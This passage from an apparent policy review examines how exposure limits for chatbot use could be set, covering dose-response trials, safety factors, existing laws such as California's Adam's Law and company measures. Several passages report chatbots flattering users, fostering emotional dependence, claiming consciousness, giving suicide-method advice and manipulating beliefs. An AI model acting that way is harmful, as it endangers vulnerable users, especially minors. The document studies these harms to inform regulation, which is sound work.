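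A small rise in average loneliness can still increase the number of people who are severely lonely. If the loneliest 1.4% of people count as severely lonely and scores follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.10 SD in the average increases the severely lonely share to 1.8%, or four more people in every thousand. According to More and colleagues, an outcome should not be used to set a limit if nobody can justify how large a change in it matters. Psychologists would therefore have to establish how large a change in loneliness matters before it could be used to set a limit on chatbot use.

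### What a safety factor would have to cover

For chemicals, safety factors allow for differences between animals and people, differences among people, and gaps in the data. Chatbot researchers study people directly, so they don't need the first allowance. But they would still need to allow for differences between a month of use and several years, between adults and adolescents, and between typical volunteers and people who are ill.

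The last difference may be the largest, because researchers often exclude the people most at risk. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (2025), a study of chatbots that imitate the user, excluded anyone with suicidal thoughts and people who had great difficulty coping with severe mental health problems. Participants had low to mild distress on average. The exclusions protected vulnerable people from possible harm in the experiment, but a level of exposure found safe in such a group might still be unsafe for vulnerable people who use the product.

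Toxicologists commonly use a factor of 10 just to account for differences among people, which would cut the invented limit from 20 minutes to 4. Nobody has the data to say whether a factor of 2, 10 or 100 would be right for chatbots. A safety factor would also protect people poorly if the harm came from a few dangerous replies, since someone in crisis could receive one in the first minute.

### Randomising the amount of use

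The most direct way to estimate a dose-response curve would be to randomly assign people to several amounts of use, such as 0, 20, 60 and 120 minutes a day, for several months. This would estimate the average effect of being assigned each amount. EFSA's standard curves have four adjustable numbers, so fitting them requires at least four doses, including zero, unless earlier research can supply the missing information.

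With the risks in the invented example, a study would need about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the harm at 60 minutes, and about 2,800 at 20 minutes. The benchmark method avoids the need for the larger study by measuring harm at doses high enough to detect it and using the curve to estimate the effect of smaller doses.

Researchers can ask heavy users to cut down, but they can hardly assign light users to two hours a day if they suspect that two hours is harmful. They could avoid this problem by recruiting only heavy users and giving each a different daily limit, though the results might not apply to anyone else.

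The month-long trial of warmth is an example of how a study could protect participants. Kirk and colleagues gave them a button that ended the conversation and alerted the team, provided educational material every week, and explained the purpose of the research at the end. Participants used the button only to report technical problems, which is reassuring about sessions of five to ten minutes but is little evidence about the safety of two hours a day.

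### Raising the dose in steps

Cancer researchers often start testing a new drug at a low dose and raise it for the next group of patients only if few in the first have serious side effects. A chatbot trial could similarly start with 20 minutes a day and assign later groups 40 and then 60. It would estimate the highest dose that keeps the rate of harm tolerable during each step.

A stopping rule, fixed in advance, would end a step early if too many people got worse. Suppose 200 people use a chatbot for 60 minutes a day, and the rule stops the trial once 16 of them become depressed. If the chatbot were harmless and the risk stayed at 4%, the rule would stop the trial less than 1% of the time. If the risk were 8.8%, as in the invented example, the rule would do so about 70% of the time.

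The main difficulty is that harm from chatbots may develop slowly. Many drug side effects appear within weeks, but people may take months to lose touch with friends, and a trial with several year-long steps could last longer than the product stays in use. Cancer patients also accept the risk of a drug trial because the drug might help them, whereas healthy volunteers have less to gain from using a chatbot more.

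Therapy chatbots are a better candidate for a trial that assigns doses, since a higher dose might help. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to twelve months and used engagement with the chatbot as an indicator of dose. The participants chose how much to use it. Researchers could find out how many sessions are enough by assigning the number at random.

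### Randomised reminders and breaks

An app could randomly decide each evening whether to suggest a break after half an hour of use. Comparing evenings with and without the suggestion would estimate its short-term effect. Assigning some people to get these suggestions for months and others to get none would also capture slower effects.

Researchers could also estimate the effect of the time itself. If reminders reduced use by 6 minutes a day and loneliness by 0.3 points, each daily minute avoided would lower loneliness by 0.05 points. This assumes that reminders affect loneliness only by reducing use, which would be false if a reminder also suggested calling a friend, since the call could reduce loneliness too. The estimate also applies only to people who respond to reminders, who are probably not the most attached. The risk to users is low, but a company could run such a test without telling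 anyone, so the main ethical issue is consent.

Deactivation experiments are easier to justify than trials that raise use, because they don't increase anyone's exposure to AI. They estimate the effect of stopping on established users who agree to it. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people, of whom 1,250 met their criteria, including a willingness to give up AI for $40 a week. Stopping suddenly could still harm people who rely on a chatbot for emotional support, so researchers might have to reduce these people's use gradually or exclude them.

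Assigning some people to halve their use would show more about dose than complete breaks do. Long follow-up also matters. Two weeks after the break, people in the two-week group had a stronger sense of competence and of acting freely (0.18 SD each), though neither difference was significant when the break ended.

Zhao and colleagues expect deactivation to become more important as people who don't use AI become rarer. Food safety researchers face the same problem with contaminants found everywhere, and More and colleagues warn that the risk at zero exposure can become very uncertain without an unexposed group. Deactivation produces a group with no current use, but earlier use may still affect its members.

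### Linking company logs to health records

None of these experiments could detect very rare harm. If chatbots doubled the yearly risk of psychosis from 1 to 2 in 100,000, a trial would need more than two million people in each group. Only the companies' logs cover that many users. Researchers could link those logs to health records and check whether people who became ill had used chatbots more beforehand than similar people who stayed well.

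A study of linked records would estimate an association, because people choose how much they use a chatbot. Updates could provide stronger evidence, since they change the product for many people at once, whatever their state of health. Morrin and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time and relate harm to model releases and updates. Linked records would also lose fewer people than repeated surveys do. In the year-long Character.AI study by Zhang and colleagues, only 37% of participants returned for the second survey.

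Privacy is the main obstacle. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) evaluated the safety of a mental health AI in 20,000 real conversations. The data contained no identifying details and came from people who had agreed to share it. This protects users but prevents researchers from matching conversations to hospital records, and people who agree to share may differ from those who refuse. Four of the study's authors worked for the company that built the model. An independent body could hold the identities, link the records itself and give researchers only the combined results.

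### Who decides what counts as harm?

The same experiment can support different limits, depending on which outcomes count as harm. Given the results of the warmth trial, a regulator concerned only with depression and anxiety would have no reason to restrict warmth, but one who counted attachment as harm would have a reason to.

For chemicals, assessors often base the limit on the outcome with the lowest bound, though More and colleagues allow them to weigh how certain each result is and what the outcome means for health. With chatbots, that default could base everyone's limit on mild sadness at the end of a week's conversations. People who want a chatbot that feels like a friend may also not consider attachment a harm.

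Companies have an interest in choosing outcomes that rarely change, and researchers have some interest in choosing ones that change easily. A panel that included clinicians and users could reduce both problems by choosing the outcomes and the benchmark response before anyone saw the results.

The panel would also have to count what people lose under a limit. Toxicologists can usually ignore a contaminant's benefits, but nutrients are a closer comparison because both too little and too much can be harmful. More and colleagues warn that when the gap between too little and too much is narrow, a cautious limit can fall below the amount people need. A limit on chatbots could similarly leave someone who has no other source of support with less than they need.

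In the invented example, cutting someone's use from 60 minutes to 20 lowers their risk of depression by 3.2 percentage points, so preventing one case means restricting about 31 people. If each of them valued the lost time at $10 a week, the restriction would cost them about $16,000 a year in total. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how severe the depression is and how long it lasts.

Researchers can estimate how much people value AI by offering them money to stop using it. Someone who accepts $40 a week presumably values AI at no more than that. But someone dependent on a chatbot might demand a high price to give up something that is harming them. AI's effect on work is also hard to value. Zhao and colleagues found no significant change in working hours when people gave up AI, but hours don't measure how much people got done.

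### A limit can expire with the next model

A limit in minutes stays valid only if a minute of use always has the same effect. In the invented example, if an update doubled the harm per minute, the limit would have to fall from 20 minutes to 10. If a better model halved the harm, the limit could rise to 40 minutes, and keeping it at 20 would restrict use needlessly.

Trials are slow compared with model releases. Zhao and colleagues ran their two-week experiment between May and July 2026 and published it in November. A year-long trial would probably end after companies had replaced the model it tested.

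Regulators could compare each new model with an older one whose long-term effects are known. The EPA notes that benchmark doses can be used to compare the potency of chemicals. If a short trial found that a new chatbot had 1.5 times the effect of the old one, a 20-minute limit would fall to about 13 minutes. This would work only if short-term effects predicted long-term ones, and they may not. The appeal of warm chatbots, for example, faded considerably over a month, so regulators would still need to monitor users after each release.

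### Change the product or limit the time?

A company could instead make each minute of use safer. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with adolescents aged 13 to 17 about subjects such as urgent safety problems, health and relationships. With no special instructions, the chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety checks. Instructions that took account of the user's age reduced this to 24.9%. If harm were proportional to these failures, the instructions would reduce it as much as cutting the number of conversations by 42%, without limiting teenagers' use.

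Changing the product also protects people who ignore reminders or would switch to another app when their time ran out. Users may lose little from the change, since Kirk and colleagues found that people rated warm chatbots no more helpful than cold ones.

The evidence for safer replies is still indirect, because *SAFE-Teen* used simulated adolescents and fewer failures may not mean less harm to real teenagers. Even with the instructions, the chatbots failed about a quarter of the checks. Without the instructions, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back, so a product that passes a short test could still fail in a longer argument. Reducing a chatbot's warmth can also increase attachment, because attachment peaks at a moderate level of warmth.

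A safer product may also attract more use. Suppose a redesign cut the added risk from 0.08 to 0.05 points per daily minute, but people then used the chatbot for 50 minutes a day instead of 30. The total added risk would rise slightly, from 2.4 to 2.5 points. Outsiders can check a time limit more easily than a change in a model's manner, although neither would be easy to enforce across many apps.

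The argument for limiting time is strongest for harm that doesn't depend on what the chatbot writes. If asking a chatbot takes the place of asking another person, as the deactivation experiment suggested, safer answers would not help. Zhao and colleagues think giving up AI altogether is neither practical nor desirable for most people, and suggest designing assistants that encourage contact with others. Before answering, an assistant might recommend asking a colleague. Researchers could test this by randomly giving some users such an assistant, without limiting anyone's time.

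## What exposure limits already exist, and what are they based on?

Lawmakers have set time limits for chatbots before trials could show how much use is safe. The rules now in force mostly require a reminder after a few hours of continuous use. From July 2027, California will go further and limit how long minors can talk to a chatbot.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who it covers | Time | What happens then |
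|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force | All users of AI companions | At the start, then every 3 hours of continuing use | A notice that the user is not communicating with a human |
| California's SB 243 | In force | Users the company knows are minors | Every 3 hours of continuing use | A reminder to take a break and that the chatbot is not human |
| China's measures on human-like AI services | In force since July 2026 | Users of human-like AI services | 2 hours of continuous use, in the draft | A prompt to take a break |
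| California's Adam's Law (SB 1119) | Signed, with time limits from 1 July 2027 | Users under 18 | 1 hour per session and 2 hours per day | The session ends, unless a parent has changed the setting |

### Reminders after two or three hours

The New York notice, set out in the New York Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), is meant to weaken users' attachment to a chatbot. It doesn't advise them to stop using it. Bores, a New York lawmaker quoted in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, argues that people know a chatbot is an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this.

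The version of California's bill described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) would have required a similar notice, reminding all users every three hours that the chatbot was not human. The final law, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, added advice to take a break but restricted the reminder to users the company knows are minors, so a 15-year-old whose age the company doesn't know may never see it.

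Few people are likely to talk to a chatbot for three hours in one sitting. The committee's analysis of SB 243 puts average use of Character.AI at about two hours a day, so an average user wouldn't see the reminder even if they did all of that at once. Someone who talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes ten times a day would exceed three hours but probably never see the reminder, because the law counts the length of a continuing interaction rather than the day's total.

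China's December 2025 draft rules required a prompt to take a break after more than two hours of continuous use, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. The draft also required companion services to make it easy to leave. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that five government bodies published the final measures in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The final measures may use a different threshold from the draft's two hours.

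*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws of twelve American states. Those in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but only some require companies to repeat this during long conversations. Most also have extra protections for minors, which generally include tools that let parents manage screen time.

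### California's limits for minors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September 2026. The law is named after Adam Raine, whose suicide led to a lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI nevertheless supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

The full text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) makes the one-hour and two-hour limits default settings that only a parent can change. If no parent's account is linked to the child's, the limits stay in place. Companies must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

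The limits could also apply to adults. A company must either determine its users' ages or apply the protections to everyone. If it applies them to everyone, it can lift the time limits only for users it actually knows to be adults.

The limits have two gaps, however. The two hours cover all of one company's chatbots combined, so a teenager who used chatbots from three companies could spend six hours a day on them. The law also sets no minimum break between sessions, so a teenager could stop after an hour, come back a minute later and talk for another hour.

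The limits may also be too broad. Many general-purpose assistants meet California's definition of a companion chatbot, so an hour of help with chemistry homework would count as much toward the limit as an hour of romantic role-play.

Adam's Law also removes SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors and does not delay this change. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, so the reminder will end six months before the new limits begin unless other legislation keeps it.

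### Where the numbers come from

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), a 26-page analysis of the bill, covers flattery, delusions and several deaths linked to chatbots, but cites no study that supports a one-hour or two-hour limit. The bill authors' announcement, the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, mentions the time limits but gives no reason for the numbers. Neither document derives the limits from an acceptable level of harm, as a toxicologist would.

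TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, told the committee that fixed limits might suit some products but not all, and that they would replace the risk assessments the same bill requires of companies. TechNet represents companies whose products would be used less under a limit, but its criticism is reasonable. Most of the harms the committee describes came from what chatbots wrote, such as advice on suicide methods, which a chatbot can give in the first ten minutes of use.

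The numbers may have come from earlier rules and advice for other technology. Another analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a default limit of one hour a day for minors on "addictive" online services. The American Academy of Pediatrics used to recommend that children have no more than two hours of entertainment screen time a day.

The academy dropped that limit for school-age children in 2016. It now advises families to set their own consistent limits and to make sure that screens don't replace sleep, exercise or time together. Britain's Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health declined to set any limit in 2019 because it considered the evidence too weak. Fixed limits remain mainly for the youngest children. The World Health Organization recommends no more than an hour a day for children aged two to four, partly so that they move and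 sleep enough.

California adopted a two-hour limit for chatbots a decade after American paediatricians abandoned one for screens. Lawmakers chose the number without evidence that harm increases at around two hours. The limit could still be reasonable, because a chatbot may be riskier than a television and a default that parents can change is less restrictive than a ban.

Some states do require evidence for other parts of their laws. Tobey and colleagues note that Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts, and that Oregon requires companies to use clinical expertise when someone keeps expressing such thoughts after seeing crisis resources.

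### Do reminders change anything?

TechNet also told the committee that there was no empirical record of whether SB 243 was working. The law had been in force for only six months.

The closest evidence on time limits comes from social media. TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers, who could enter a passcode to continue. According to internal documents NPR reported on in 2024, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. A reminder that people can dismiss may do very little, though results from a short-video app may not apply to chatbots, and the limit could have had larger effects on a few people than the average shows.

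There are also reasons to doubt that telling people a chatbot isn't human will weaken their attachment to it. The AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did not weaken persuasion, probably because it gave people no new information. Attachment is a different outcome, but reminding users that a chatbot isn't human probably gives them no new information either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a paper by Fraser and colleagues, which reports that users are often fully aware that a companion chatbot is not a person and still find the relationship meaningful. The committee also quotes Minnesota's attorney general, who found that the design of these products makes them seem misleadingly human despite reminders that they are not real.

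A reminder might harm someone in distress. If a lonely person has just told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, a notice that no human is listening could prompt them to call a friend, or it could make them feel more alone. A forced stop carries a similar risk. Adam's Law requires companies to refer children in crisis to a helpline, but its time limits have no exception for a child who is still talking about the crisis when the hour ends. No trial has established how often either interruption helps or hurts.

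The new laws could help answer these questions. Once Adam's Law takes full effect, a Californian aged 17 years and 11 months will face the time limits and one who has just turned 18 will not. The two should otherwise be very similar, so a sudden difference in use or loneliness at the eighteenth birthday would probably be due to the limits and the other protections that end on the same day. Researchers could also use the nine state laws that begin in 2027 to compare states with one another before and after each law starts.

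### What companies do voluntarily

OpenAI added break reminders for long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025. The company did not announce how long a session has to be to trigger a reminder, or publish a test of the effect on users. Without a published time threshold, outsiders can't easily check whether the reminder comes too late.

Character.AI initially notified users after an hour-long session. In October 2025, after several lawsuits, it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. During the transition, it limited them to two hours a day and then lowered the limit. The ban is the strictest measure by a large company, and it depends on the company's ability to identify minors.

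Other companies mostly leave the decision to parents. According to the committee's analysis of SB 1119, Meta's parental controls for chatbots include daily time limits. OpenAI lets parents switch off features such as memory and be notified if their child seems to be in acute distress. These controls protect children only if their parents set them up, and children with the least parental support may well need protection most.

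### Limits on strength

Other rules restrict what a chatbot may do, however long someone uses it. New York adopted such a law on 28 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that the law bars companies from offering twelve categories of "unsafe" features to minors or to users whose age they haven't checked, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The law covers most chatbots that hold an ongoing conversation, not just those sold as companions.

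Adam's Law also limits the strength of exposure. From July 2027, companies must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering a child excessively, or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support. These rules are better supported by evidence than the time limits, since experiments have shown that warmth and flattery affect people.

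They could still increase attachment, which peaked at moderate warmth in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A company that removed only the most obvious displays of feeling might leave its product near that peak. The trial enrolled only adults, though, and children may not be put off by the same things.

Developers and regulators have also tried to define a dangerous level of persuasive ability for the most capable models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists four risks that developers of these models must always assess if they sign its safety chapter. One is harmful manipulation, which the code describes as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Developers define their own risk levels, so there is no common limit on how many points a model may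 shift people on an opinion scale.

Google DeepMind added a similar threshold to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

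OpenAI's decision would be easier to defend if persuasive ability mattered little outside the laboratory. The experiment by Velez and colleagues gives some support for this, because hidden persuasion had a weak effect. But the open conversation had a large effect, so a company still has reason to measure what its models can do when people engage with them.

A threshold for ability is also difficult to apply to a finished product. The levers experiments showed that further training and different instructions can each make the same model more persuasive. A developer that tested a model once, with ordinary instructions, could therefore underestimate how persuasive a customer could make it.
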